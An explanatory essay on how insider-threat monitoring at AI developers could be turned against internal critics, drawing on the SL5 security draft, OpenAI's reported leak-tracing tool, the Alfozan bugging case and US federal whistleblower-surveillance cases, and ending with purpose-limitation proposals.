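# Keeping insider-threat monitoring at AI developers from being used against internal critics

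## Why AI developers monitor their staff, and how monitoring can reach critics

Insider-threat monitoring means collecting and searching records about an organisation's staff to prevent theft, sabotage or spying by insiders. An insider is anyone with authorised access to the organisation's systems, premises or secrets, including contractors. A company's insider-threat program is the people, rules and software it uses for this work. A presidential order requires United States agencies that handle classified information to run such programs. The companies that develop the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, face growing pressure to run strong ones too.

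AI developers mainly need to protect their model weights and research secrets. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Research secrets are the methods, results and design choices that would help a rival build something comparable. To protect both, a company uses monitoring data, which means every record about staff that its insider-threat program collects or can search, from door badge records to chat messages. Some of this data comes from user activity monitoring, software that records what an identified person does on a device or network.

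The same data can expose an internal critic, meaning an employee who objects to the company's conduct, whether to colleagues, managers, the board, a regulator or the public. The message archive that an investigator searches for evidence of theft also contains the critic's complaints, the names of colleagues who agreed, and perhaps a note to a journalist. The law forbids punishing people for making some reports of wrongdoing or danger, known as protected disclosures, but an investigator who runs a broad search will still see them.

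### What each kind of record shows

The usual sources differ a good deal in how much they give away about a person's opinions.

| Record | What it can show about theft | What it can show about dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs for weights, code and documents | Someone opens or copies files that their work does not require | Who read the safety report that later reached a regulator |
| Device and network activity | Company files move to a USB drive or a personal account | An employee saves evidence for a lawyer |
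| Email and chat messages | Someone offers material to a rival or a foreign government | Opinions of management, allies, drafts of an open letter, contact with reporters |
| Badge records and cameras | Someone enters a room without permission | Who meets whom, and who visits the compliance office |
| Questions to internal AI tools | Someone tries to locate secrets, rooms or executives | What worries an employee, before they have told anyone |
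| Personnel files | Conflicts at work, outside jobs, a coming resignation | Grievances, and bad reviews that followed an objection |

Logging access to model weights poses little risk to internal critics. Few employees ever need to copy a full set of weights, so a program can flag the copying itself without reading anything employees wrote. Monitoring messages poses much more risk, because an investigator has to read them to learn anything, and most of what they contain has nothing to do with theft.

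Copying files to a personal account is a hard case because both a thief and an internal critic may do it. In March 2024 the US Justice Department announced charges against Linwei Ding, a Google employee, for moving trade secrets from Google's network to his personal account while he had secret ties to AI companies in China. The charges concerned thousands of pages of confidential information, and a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026, according to a Reuters report that NDTV carried later that year. An employee who fears that the company will bury a bad test result, and who sends a copy home for a lawyer to look at, could leave an identical first entry in the log. To tell the two apart, somebody has to find out how much was copied, what the files contain and where they went next. How far that person may look, and who learns the results, matters more to the critic than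 whether the log exists.

Employees' questions to internal AI tools are a newer source of monitoring data, and an unusually revealing one. People type a few keywords into a search box, but they write whole sentences to a chat assistant with access to company documents, often including their reason for asking. If an employee asks the assistant whether anyone told the board about a failed safety test, the log records that concern with the employee's name and the time, perhaps weeks before the employee decides to raise it.

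Records also link an act to an account, but someone other than the account's owner may have used it. The security firm Hacktron AI told Reuters that in July 2026 three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and that they reached some of OpenAI's internal systems. An intruder who uses a stolen account leaves a trail under the employee's name. This gives developers good reason both to monitor accounts and to be slow to accuse their owners.

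### The pressure to monitor more

In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*. It identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights and described five security levels, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Each level corresponds to the kind of attacker a company could hold off, and later work on the security of AI companies has adopted the scale. In *Security*, an undated talk put online by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 deals with more advanced criminal groups or insiders, and level 5 is for a company that has become a state's priority target. The speaker guessed that most leading developers had roughly finished level 2 and were working towards level 3. Companies do not publish this information, but if the guess is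 right, most leading developers' next step includes defending against insiders.

The institute's task force, a non-profit effort with participants from AI companies, government and the datacenter industry, has since drafted requirements for the top level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary, non-binding draft (version 0.1). It focuses on measures with long lead times, so that a company could move to level 5 by 2028 or 2029 if it chose. The acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, with the caution that being listed does not imply endorsement.

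For staff, the draft proposes five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. The company assigns one to every position according to its access to protected models and critical infrastructure, from ordinary corporate access at the bottom to the custodians of the weights at the top. Obligations then rise with the tier:

- Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one that the US government uses for security clearances. At SenL-4 and SenL-5 the company also interviews the employee and the employee's references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest tier and every 13 months at the highest.
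- At SenL-1 and SenL-2 an employee signs a standard non-disclosure agreement and acknowledges the monitoring. SenL-3 adds reports of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs, SenL-4 adds notice of travel, and SenL-5 adds restrictions that continue after the employee has left.
- Monitoring starts with periodic criminal-record checks and account audits. At SenL-5 it becomes intensive monitoring of how the person interacts with the most closely guarded systems.

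Tying scrutiny to access has an advantage for critics. A person who has no access to the weights should attract only light monitoring. Under the draft, top-tier monitoring focuses on what people do on particular systems rather than on everything they write. But the people best placed to notice a dangerous model tend to be the ones who work on it, so under a tiered scheme the company holds the most information about its best-informed potential critics.

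The draft also reproduces a control that should worry anyone who argues with management. It comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose catalogue of security controls the draft builds on. NIST holds that some insider crimes often follow "ongoing patterns of disgruntled behavior" and conflicts with colleagues, and that such signs can guide more targeted monitoring. It also warns that using personnel records could raise significant privacy concerns, and calls for lawyers to take part. Thiergart and colleagues add that the insider-threat program should coordinate with human resources, and that risk indicators should trigger protective steps such as suspending a person's access. Their controls on the program, screening and access agreements have no exception for an employee whose only conflict with colleagues was raising an objection. They leave monitoring techniques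 and trigger thresholds to a separate framework document.

The inference would mislead even if NIST is right about the past cases, as it may well be. Suppose a hypothetical company has 3,000 employees, and two of them are planning a theft and have a record of quarrels at work. Another 150 have a similar record because they argue with their managers about safety, pay or anything else. A rule that flags everyone with such a record would flag 152 people, and only one flag in 76 would be correct. The investigator would then have to examine all 152 more closely, including most of the company's outspoken critics.

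Protecting research secrets gives AI developers a reason to monitor staff even more widely. A later RAND report extends the framework from weights to what RAND calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind progress in AI. A company can gather its weights in a few places and lock them down, but insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and employees' memories, so RAND considers them far harder to contain. A company that worries only about weights can do much to protect them with technical controls. The SL5 draft, for example, includes a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so that a thief could not get them out even if other defences failed. That limit works without monitoring anyone, but no equivalent exists for an idea that an engineer can explain over lunch, and a company that wants to stop ideas from leaving will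 be tempted to read what employees write to one another.

Developers also face political pressure. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to secure American AI systems, with personnel security as one of its five areas of work. Some of the strongest calls for tighter security have come from inside the companies. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI employees had taken complaints about lax security to senior leaders and the board, some before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. They said anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights.

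In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members after an outsider had hacked into the company. He was an internal critic, and he was criticising weak security, so critics and security staff can be on the same side. One of Reuters' sources said that by August 2026 OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on the security problem.

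### The Alfozan case

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder in an executive conference room at its San Francisco offices. Somebody had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the back of a television. On October 9, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and 35-year-old Saudi national. The company dismissed him.

*Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (The Korea Times, 2026) summarises the evidence in the criminal complaint. The room had no security camera when the device was put there, but cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near it almost a dozen times in September. A bag left in another room held his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder. OpenAI said it had used its own models to work out what the device was and where it had come from.

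Prosecutors also allege that he asked an internal productivity tool about buildings, meeting rooms and executives' whereabouts over about a month ending on September 16, according to The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* (2026). Reuters, citing a court filing, reports that he used an employee AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which OpenAI officials were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers.

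Prosecutors accuse Alfozan of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, an offence that carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with espionage or trade secret theft. In a filing of October 18, they said he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for an AI venture. They said he might have wanted to advance his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that the judge, Alex Tse, kept him in custody the day after the filing as a flight risk.

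In mid-November, prosecutors told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On November 24, Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said there was no spy story before him, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them of meetings at OpenAI, and trade-secret material on his computer. The recordings are serious if the jury accepts them. The material on the computer is harder to weigh, since an engineer may hold confidential files for ordinary reasons. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay. OpenAI has said it sees no sign that he improperly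 accessed or took weights, source code or customer data.

The order in which OpenAI seems to have run its searches is relevant to the design of a monitoring program. It started from a physical object in a particular room. Cameras and the contents of a bag pointed to one person, and his questions to internal tools fitted the same pattern. None of the published evidence depends on what he thought of the company's management. A program that opened personal records only after an event of this kind could have built most of this case.

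Supporters of broader monitoring can fairly argue that an automatic alert might have stopped Alfozan earlier. According to prosecutors, he put questions to the internal tool for weeks before anyone found the recorder, and nothing in these reports suggests that his questions raised an alarm at the time. But a rule broad enough to flag every employee who asks where the executives meet, and who will be in the room, would also flag an employee looking for the right person to complain to. Whether such an alert is worth having depends on how narrowly the company can define it and on what happens to the innocent questions it flags.

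According to The Free Press Journal, prosecutors also allege that a chatbot account associated with Alfozan's wife was used to send prompts about building a recorder. Companies such as OpenAI sell chatbots to the public, so their customers include their own staff and their staff's families. These companies may therefore hold private conversations that an ordinary employer could not see. A policy that covers only internal tools leaves those conversations out.

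### A tool for tracing leaks

A leak investigation is an inquiry into who passed company information to an outsider, usually the press. Security programs are most likely to come into conflict with critics during these investigations, which AI has made much easier to run.

According to the news site The Information, OpenAI's security team uses a special version of ChatGPT to look for internal leakers. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT to hunt down internal leakers* describes the procedure. When an article about the company's internal affairs appears, security staff paste its text into the tool, which can search internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. The tool looks for files or channels that contain the published information, shows who had access to them, and suggests possible sources.

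The evidence for all this is thin. The Information relied on a single unnamed source, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has ever caught anyone this way. The Decoder adds that OpenAI engineers have presented the design of an internal agent that answers questions in plain language and draws on Slack messages and documents, and speculates that the leak tool might be based on that design. The report is still useful because it describes a tool that any large AI developer could build quickly.

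A company can have legitimate reasons to want such a tool. A news story may reveal a research method or a product plan to anyone who reads it, including a foreign intelligence service. But the procedure works the same way whether an article exposes a trade secret, a safety failure or an executive's misconduct.

The output can also lead the security team to mistake past dissent for evidence of guilt, without anyone having decided that it should count. Suppose that 40 people could open the document behind a story. The tool has narrowed the field from thousands to 40, but at least 39 of them may have done nothing, and the team still has to choose among them. The obvious next step is to ask which of them had a motive, and that puts anyone who had argued against the policy in the document, or complained about the executive in the story, at the top of the list.

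When investigators had to spend weeks reading messages to trace a leak, a company had reason to save the effort for serious cases. If the security team only has to paste an article into a chat window, which takes a minute, it can look for the source of every unflattering story.

### Who could misuse the data, and how

Abuse of monitoring data is more likely to begin with a request from someone who has the authority to make it, worded like ordinary security work, than with a break-in or a forged order.

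After a damaging article, an executive might ask the head of security to find out who talked to the reporter. Refusing is awkward if the head of security reports to that executive, and the request looks legitimate because the article did contain internal information. Once the search produces a name or a short list of names, the company can dismiss the critic for breach of confidentiality without ever mentioning the subject of the article. It may also learn who spoke to a regulator about the same matter, since the search covers their messages too.

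A manager who wants to get rid of a known critic but has no grounds to dismiss her can tell the security team that he is worried about how she handles data, and ask for the last six months of her activity. Over six months, almost anyone will have sent a file to a private address or opened a document that had little to do with their work. Because the breach is real, the dismissal is difficult to challenge. The unfairness lies in the choice of whom to search, which can be detected only by comparing her case with those of colleagues who did the same things but were not searched.

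An investigator may harm a critic without intending to. Suppose a legitimate alert about a large download leads an investigator to open an employee's messages. The download has an innocent explanation, but the messages show that the employee has been writing to a regulator, and the investigator includes this in the case summary as background. If the program shares its work with human resources and legal staff, as the SL5 draft recommends, people who decide on promotions and dismissals will learn the critic's name, even though nobody asked for it.

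Investigators who can search staff records are insiders too, and they can act for themselves or for someone who pays them. In 2022 a US jury found Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, guilty of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to unmask critics on the platform, a case The Straits Times recalls in its report on Alfozan. Abouammo targeted Twitter users, but staff records would serve a similar purpose. A foreign intelligence service looking for someone to recruit would value a searchable archive of who distrusts whom at an AI company.

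A critic can face consequences far milder than dismissal. Adverse action, the general term for measures that harm an employee, includes demotion and loss of access, and a security program controls access directly. Suspending a researcher's access to a model because of a risk indicator takes minutes and requires no finding that she did anything wrong. The suspension stops her work and, if her complaint concerned the model, also cuts her off from the evidence.

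Monitoring can discourage criticism even when nobody searches employees' messages. The OpenAI employees who warned their leaders and board about weak security had to write to people, compare notes and put their criticism on record. If they had expected the security team to read those messages for signs of disloyalty, some of them would probably have kept quiet, and the company would have heard less about the weaknesses it is now spending heavily to repair.

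## What United States government programs show about monitoring and whistleblowers

US federal agencies have monitored their staff for spies and leakers for far longer than AI developers have. They must also obey laws that protect whistleblowers (employees who report wrongdoing or danger), but their monitoring has picked up whistleblowers' messages several times. Inspectors general and congressional staff then investigated, so outsiders can follow some of these cases almost day by day.

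### The 2011 order and its whistleblower clause

In January 2011, after WikiLeaks had published secret US documents, the White House budget office sent agencies advice on guarding classified information. The advice alarmed the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. In *Obama's New Executive Order Has More Balance than Initial Post-WikiLeaks Response*, POGO pointed out that the budget office had recommended monitoring employee "grumpiness" to identify potential leakers. POGO thought the executive order that followed answered many of its concerns.

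President Barack Obama signed that order, *Executive Order 13587* (2011), on October 7, 2011. It covers every agency that operates or uses classified computer networks. Each agency head must run an insider-threat program, send a yearly self-assessment to a committee of senior officials, and appoint a senior official to oversee the protection of classified information. The order also created the National Insider Threat Task Force, led jointly by the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The task force had a year to write minimum standards, binding on the whole executive branch, and must assess whether agencies meet them. Obama sent the standards to agencies in November 2012.

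Under section 7(e) of the order, the task force, the agencies' programs and everything else the order sets up "shall not seek to deter, detect, or mitigate" disclosures that the whistleblower laws protect. Those laws include the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers most federal employees, and a 1998 act for the intelligence agencies.

The words "seek to" allow most of the later trouble. An agency breaks the promise only if it sets out to find or discourage protected disclosures. If it comes across a letter to Congress while looking for a spy or someone who leaked unlawfully, it has kept the promise. The order contains no instructions on whether the investigator must then stop reading, who else may see the letter, or when the agency must delete it.

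The promise is also hard to enforce. Under section 7(i), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. The task force can assess agencies' programs, but it is part of the same executive branch, and it must consult an agency's head before examining that agency's systems. An employee who suspects that a program is being used to find whistleblowers therefore has to persuade an inspector general or a member of Congress to investigate.

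### The FDA and its device scientists

The best-documented case began before the order and involved ordinary office computers. Between April 2010 and October 2011, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) monitored five scientists who reviewed medical devices. Two reports on the monitoring appeared in February 2014. The HHS Office of Inspector General, which oversees the FDA's parent department, published *Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Computer Monitoring of Certain Employees* (2014). The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Limitless Surveillance at the FDA* (2014) was prepared by congressional staff for Representative Darrell Issa and Senator Charles Grassley, both Republicans. The case had become partisan by then, and House Democrats defended the surveillance by citing the inspector general's findings, according to the Associated Press' *Republicans blast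 FDA monitoring of whistleblowers* (2014). The two reports agree on most of the facts and differ mainly in their judgments of those facts.

The scientists' managers knew they were internal critics. Since 2007, the scientists had complained that the FDA was letting through unsafe devices for detecting breast and colon cancer. They took these complaints to Congress, the inspector general, Obama's transition team and the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that protects federal whistleblowers.

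Newspapers then began to quote internal documents. In January 2009 The New York Times described the FDA's review of a breast-imaging device, and the manufacturer complained the same day. That October a Wall Street Journal reporter quoted an internal memo in a call with the acting director of the FDA's device centre. The centre asked its technical staff who had opened the files. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, they found one person who had no valid reason to open them. The inspector general withheld the person's name because he might be a protected whistleblower, but the congressional staff identify the first scientist the FDA monitored as Robert Smith, a medical officer who had by then sued the agency.

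In March 2010 The New York Times quoted Smith in another article, about an application from GE Healthcare. The company's lawyers wrote to the FDA to demand an investigation. Their letter reached the centre's executive officer on April 21, and the FDA installed monitoring software on Smith's computer the next day.

It is still unclear who approved the monitoring. The centre's director, Jeffrey Shuren, told the congressional staff that the FDA's chief information officer, Lori Davis, had authorised it. Davis remembered the centre's executive officer asking whether her office could do it. Her office said it could, and she took that exchange as the authorisation. The chief information security officer called himself "a pass through" between the people who asked for the monitoring and the technicians who did it. Davis knew of no written approval, and the contractor who led the monitoring said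 the FDA gave him no legal guidance. His instructions were to look for key words, including the numbers the FDA assigns to device applications.

The technicians used two programs. Spector took a screenshot every few seconds and recorded each keystroke, including passwords. EnCase copied the computer's contents and sometimes those of personal memory sticks the scientist had plugged into it. According to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, the FDA also reconstructed files that someone had deleted from a personal stick before connecting it to an FDA machine.

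The monitoring software, Spector, captured messages to Congress without anyone having to target them. The executive officer had drawn up a short list of search terms, but the technicians could not set Spector to record only what matched them. It recorded everything, and they later went through tens of thousands of screenshots by hand to find the relevant ones. The collection therefore contained whatever a scientist had on the screen, including emails to congressional staff, letters to a lawyer, messages to the Office of Special Counsel, and drafts of whistleblower complaints with editing notes in the margins.

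The contractors sent Davis an interim report on June 3, 2010. They could not definitively connect Smith to the release of confidential applications, but they reported his emails with journalists, Congress and the Project On Government Oversight, and said that he had ghostwritten reports for his subordinates. The FDA had added a second scientist to the monitoring after about a month, and it now added three more. It also declined to renew Smith's contract. Managers also had complaints about his performance, and the congressional staff criticised them for repeatedly requesting a criminal investigation when they could have dealt with those complaints themselves.

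The inspector general's office turned down those requests, noting that contact with the press and Congress was lawful and that it saw no evidence of a crime. The Justice Department also declined the case in November 2010. The monitoring continued into 2011.

The surveillance files themselves later leaked. In May 2012, a contractor hired by the health department to convert and print them posted about 80,000 pages on a public website, where anyone could search them for six days. The pages included the scientists' messages to Congress and to their lawyers, along with some of the confidential business information that the FDA had started monitoring to protect. Officials had ticked boxes on the order form stating that the files held nothing personal or sensitive.

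The HHS Office of Inspector General cleared the FDA on the central question of intent. It considered the agency's worries about leaks reasonable and found no evidence that anyone had used Spector to target messages to particular people or had opened the keystroke logs. But it faulted the FDA for having no policy on monitoring and for not determining beforehand, with a lawyer's help, whether such broad surveillance complied with the Constitution and the whistleblower laws. The congressional staff went further, concluding that the surveillance was unlawful, regardless of intent, to the extent that it covered messages to Congress and the Office of Special Counsel.

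Congressional staff say the FDA's monitoring of its scientists never revealed who had leaked to The New York Times or The Wall Street Journal. The device centre did believe it had caught an employee emailing confidential business information in July or August 2010, and it told the companies concerned. The FDA would have had a better chance of explaining the original leaks by searching its existing records, as it did in October 2009 when it checked who had opened a file. In 2010 it was still trying to explain past leaks, but it recorded what the scientists did next. Managers could not give the congressional staff a clear reason for this.

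Harris (2014), testifying for the FDA, cited an agency chemist named Liang who admitted trading shares between 2006 and 2011 on confidential data about drugs under review and received a 60-month sentence. Monitoring programs exist to catch this kind of insider. But investigators can find evidence of such a crime by comparing the files an employee opened with the shares he bought, without reading anyone's letters to Congress.

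The FDA most lacked a person outside the dispute who could refuse or narrow the monitoring request before the monitoring began. Warning staff did not make up for that. Each time the scientists logged on, they had to press "OK" on a notice stating that they had no right of privacy on the system, so the FDA could say they had consented to all of the monitoring.

In September 2013 the FDA issued an interim policy that let only the commissioner, the deputy commissioner or the chief operating officer approve monitoring, and only in writing. The inspector general thought that this dealt with his recommendations. The congressional staff disagreed, because officials could still capture and read protected messages once monitoring was approved. They wanted limits on what the agency could collect, and a filter to stop it keeping or sharing protected messages. The staff had the better argument, because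 requiring a more senior signature helps only if the person signing is less involved in the dispute. Shuren, the head of the centre that the scientists were criticising, knew about the monitoring and did not object.

### The emails that CIA security collected

More than two years after the order, the same thing happened at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). On March 19, 2014, CIA security staff told Charles McCullough, then inspector general for the intelligence agencies as a whole, that routine monitoring of government computers had led them to open an inquiry. During the inquiry, they had obtained emails between congressional staff and the executive director of whistleblowing and source protection in McCullough's own office. Most of the emails concerned whistleblower complaints that were pending or in preparation. CIA security then compiled a report with excerpts, according to a passage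 from McCullough's memo in an opinion column in The Hill.

McCullough notified the congressional intelligence committees on March 28 and sent a clarification three days later. The Washington Times (2018) reports that he called the CIA's collection "lawful and justified". Eddington, in an article for the legal website Just Security, notes that McCullough also warned of a chilling effect on whistleblowers. Both judgements can be right. A security team that comes across whistleblowers' emails during routine monitoring has not broken the 2011 promise, because it was not trying to detect whistleblowing, but the complaints still end up in a security report.

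A filter would have been easier to build here than at the FDA, because the official handled only whistleblower cases and his address could have been known in advance. A monitoring program can exclude a short list of such addresses or store anything involving them separately. Grassley (2014) suggested something similar in *Whistleblower Protections*, a Senate speech from that April. He wanted agencies to separate whistleblowers' messages from the rest, let only certain staff open them, and keep disclosures from going back to the officials they accused.

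That last danger may have been real. The National Memo's *After CIA Gets Secret Whistleblower Email, Congress Worries About More Spying* reported, based on unnamed sources, that the CIA's inspector general, David Buckley, had somehow obtained an email from the whistleblowing official to Grassley's office. The email concerned allegations that Buckley had failed to properly investigate a case of retaliation. The CIA denied the charges, and the public account does not settle the matter.

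One safeguard did work, in that CIA security told the inspector general what it had collected and he told Congress nine days later. Grassley asked for the two notices in April 2014 and was still asking three years later (Grassley, 2017). The notices became public only in November 2018, when Michael Atkinson, who by then held McCullough's old post, delivered them within two weeks of a new request. He said he shared the senator's concerns, according to the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community Delivers Declassified Congressional Notifications* (2018). For more than four years, intelligence staff deciding whether to email the whistleblowing office could not know that CIA security had read its messages.

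The Director of National Intelligence assured Senators Chuck Grassley and Ron Wyden that new monitoring programs would not intentionally target whistleblowers, but conceded that some safeguards were still under development. According to Grassley's office, the two senators answered that real protection had to include procedures for messages that an agency collects inadvertently.

In May 2026, a career CIA officer, James Erdman III, told a Senate committee that the agency had illegally monitored the computers and phones of staff in the Director's Initiative Group, including their contact with whistleblowers. The CIA disputed his status as a whistleblower. Grassley (2026) treated the claims as unproven and asked the current inspector general to investigate.

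### Grassley's argument with the FBI

Grassley had meanwhile tried to find out how the FBI's insider-threat program distinguished whistleblowers from spies. In December 2013 he asked for its training materials, including the films *Betrayed* and *Game of Pawns*. The FBI sent him the films two weeks later. On April 4, 2014, it sent officials to brief his staff and the staff of Senator Patrick Leahy, the Democrat who chaired the Judiciary Committee.

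Grassley and the FBI gave different accounts of that meeting. In a Senate speech six days later, Grassley said that the head of the program had told the staff not to worry, because whistleblowers had to "register" to be protected and the program would then know to avoid them. He said the officials walked out after ten minutes. According to an internal log from the FBI (2014), the staffers had asked for a briefing on insider threats and then "badgered" the officials about whistleblowing, until the officials decided the meeting had no point and left. An FBI spokesman said in *Intelligence security initiatives have chilling effect on federal whistleblowers, critics say* that the bureau did not plan to register anybody and that there had been a misunderstanding.

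The log does not mention registering, but it records the official saying that, as far as he knew, the FBI suspends any insider-threat investigation of a person who turns out to be a whistleblower. Grassley's staff may have heard that and concluded that the FBI must first learn who the whistleblowers are. Both accounts point to the same flaw. A rule that protects only known whistleblowers does not protect an employee who has written to an inspector general in confidence, unless she gives up the secrecy that was keeping her safe.

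The FBI's rules also did not protect many people whom most of us would call whistleblowers. At a March 2015 Senate Judiciary Committee hearing, published as *Whistleblower Retaliation at the FBI* (2021), Grassley said the FBI was the only federal agency that did not protect employees who reported wrongdoing to their direct supervisors. To be protected, they had to report to one of a handful of senior officials.

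Michael German, a former undercover FBI agent, said he had wanted to report an illegal recording to the head of the Tampa office, one of the officials designated to receive protected complaints. His office asked him to put the complaint in an email, which it would forward. The FBI later argued that he had lost his protection by sending it through an intermediary. German also cited a 2009 survey in which 42 percent of FBI agents said they had not reported all the misconduct they saw, and 85 percent said they would report any misconduct to their direct supervisor. A monitoring program that exempted only people protected by the FBI's rules would not have exempted most of these agents.

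### Presidential Policy Directive 19

Revoking an intelligence officer's security clearance is the equivalent of cutting off an AI researcher's access to a model. The officer can no longer do the job, and the agency can present the revocation as a security measure rather than a punishment.

On October 10, 2012, a year after the insider-threat order, Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 19 to close that route. POGO's *President Obama Issues Landmark Directive for National Security and Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* sets out its main terms. Agencies may not retaliate against intelligence employees for protected disclosures, whether through personnel actions or through their security clearances. Each agency must have a process for reviewing retaliation complaints. If the agency rejects a complaint, the employee can appeal to a board of inspectors general. Employees who win can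 get their jobs back and receive compensation.

The board lets employees take a grievance to people outside the agency that punished them, which the 2011 order does not, although those people still work for the executive branch. Grassley considered the directive weaker than the protections he had been trying to pass, and complained that it had undercut them by making a law look unnecessary. Congress then enacted its own version in Title VI of the Intelligence Authorization Act of 2014, which the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Whistleblower Protections* lists beside the directive and the 1998 act. Employees no longer have to rely on the White House alone, because a president cannot repeal a statute the way he or she can withdraw a directive. Grassley was concerned that the bill still left the agencies to write some of the procedures.

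The board also took time to start working. A year and a half after the directive, the *Whistleblowing and Source Protection Program Spring 2014 Update* (2014), from the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, described a complaint-tracking system and standard forms as foundations for the appeals process.

Two FBI cases show how whistleblowers fared without an outside appeal. At the time of the 2015 hearing, FBI employees could not take a retaliation case beyond the Justice Department, the FBI's parent. Jane Turner, an agent whom the FBI fired after she reported colleagues for taking souvenirs from Ground Zero, waited more than ten years for the department to uphold her claim. Robert Kobus, who had reported fraud in attendance records, waited more than nine. Grassley knew of nobody who had suffered any consequence for retaliating against them. Because both employees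 eventually won, a count of successful claims would make the system look better than it was. It is at least as useful to know how long each case took and what happened to the manager.

### Where the comparison with a company breaks down

Monitoring in the federal cases worked much as it does at an AI developer, though the legal setting is quite different. Spector collected everything for the same reason that a message archive does, and the FDA's check on who had opened a leaked file was a slower version of the leak-tracing tool that OpenAI reportedly uses.

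The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, restrains the government, not private employers, and the Whistleblower Protection Act covers federal employees. The inspector general put so much weight on the FDA's failure to consult lawyers in time because lawyers would have found these limits. A company's lawyers would find fewer limits and might well approve the same surveillance. Its employees have to rely on various other laws and on whatever the company has promised them.

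When FDA managers sought a criminal investigation, two bodies outside the agency, the inspector general and the Justice Department, refused. By contrast, a company's head of security can run an entire investigation without asking anyone outside the company, and the company can then dismiss the employee.

Government agencies also find it harder than private companies to keep such cases quiet. The congressional staff interviewed seven witnesses and reviewed some 70,000 documents on the FDA, even though the agency withheld material, citing the scientists' lawsuit. The FBI had to hand over its unflattering log of the April 2014 meeting under the Freedom of Information Act. No such law applies to private companies. If an AI developer had monitored five researchers in the same way, the public would probably learn of it only through a lawsuit, a regulator or another leak.

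Filtering is also harder for a company than for an agency. Federal law names offices where an employee can safely take a complaint, such as Congress, an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, and an agency can program their addresses into its software. Critics at an AI company write to one another more often than to those offices. If an engineer asks three colleagues whether they share her doubts about a test result, no list of protected addresses will cover her messages.

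A company can act faster than a government agency. The FDA took more than a year to produce even interim rules after its commissioner told it to, whereas a company's board could adopt better ones at its next meeting. If the company also writes its promise to leave whistleblowers alone into employment contracts, an employee may be able to sue when the company breaks it, a right that Obama's order expressly withheld.

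## Deciding what the program may look for

In his order, President Obama promised that agencies would not "seek to" find whistleblowers, but this did not protect those they found by accident. A company can make a stricter promise by deciding, before it collects any data, what its program may look for and in which records. Such a promise rests on purpose limitation, the rule that nobody may use data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for.

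In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids them to process it later in ways incompatible with those purposes. In 2013 the Article 29 Working Party, an independent European advisory body on data protection, issued an opinion on the same principle in the law that the GDPR replaced. Mondaq's *New data protection guidance welcomed* reports that, under the opinion, an organisation must settle its purpose by the time it collects the data, and in enough detail to show what kinds of processing the purpose covers. A law firm's summary, WSGR Data Advisor's *European regulators opine on purpose limitation principle* (2013), lists "IT-security" among the generic descriptions to avoid. "Managing insider risk" would also be too generic. The summary advises companies to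 break broad purposes into sub-purposes.

The European rule allows new uses that are compatible with the original one, which is open to interpretation. A security team could argue that tracing a press leak is compatible with preventing theft, since in both cases company information has got out. A company that wants to protect its critics therefore has to list the uses it forbids. In the United States, where privacy law varies by state and sector, it will have to make most of these commitments voluntarily.

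### Assets, harms, data and forbidden uses

An enforceable purpose statement has four parts, and each can be written so loosely that it permits anything.

| Part | Too vague to enforce | Narrow enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Protected assets | "Confidential information" | The model weights, code, datasets and rooms in a written register |
| Harms | "Threats to the company" | Copying, altering, destroying or passing on a registered asset without permission |
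| Permitted data | "Activity on company systems" | Access and transfer logs for registered assets; messages only after evidence of a specific act |
| Forbidden uses | "We respect employees' rights" | No search to learn who criticised management, joined a petition or wrote to a regulator |

To test a draft statement, a company can write twenty hypothetical search requests, some proper and some not, and ask two people who did not write the statement to use it to sort them. If they disagree about more than one or two, investigators will disagree too, and one under pressure from an executive will choose the looser reading.

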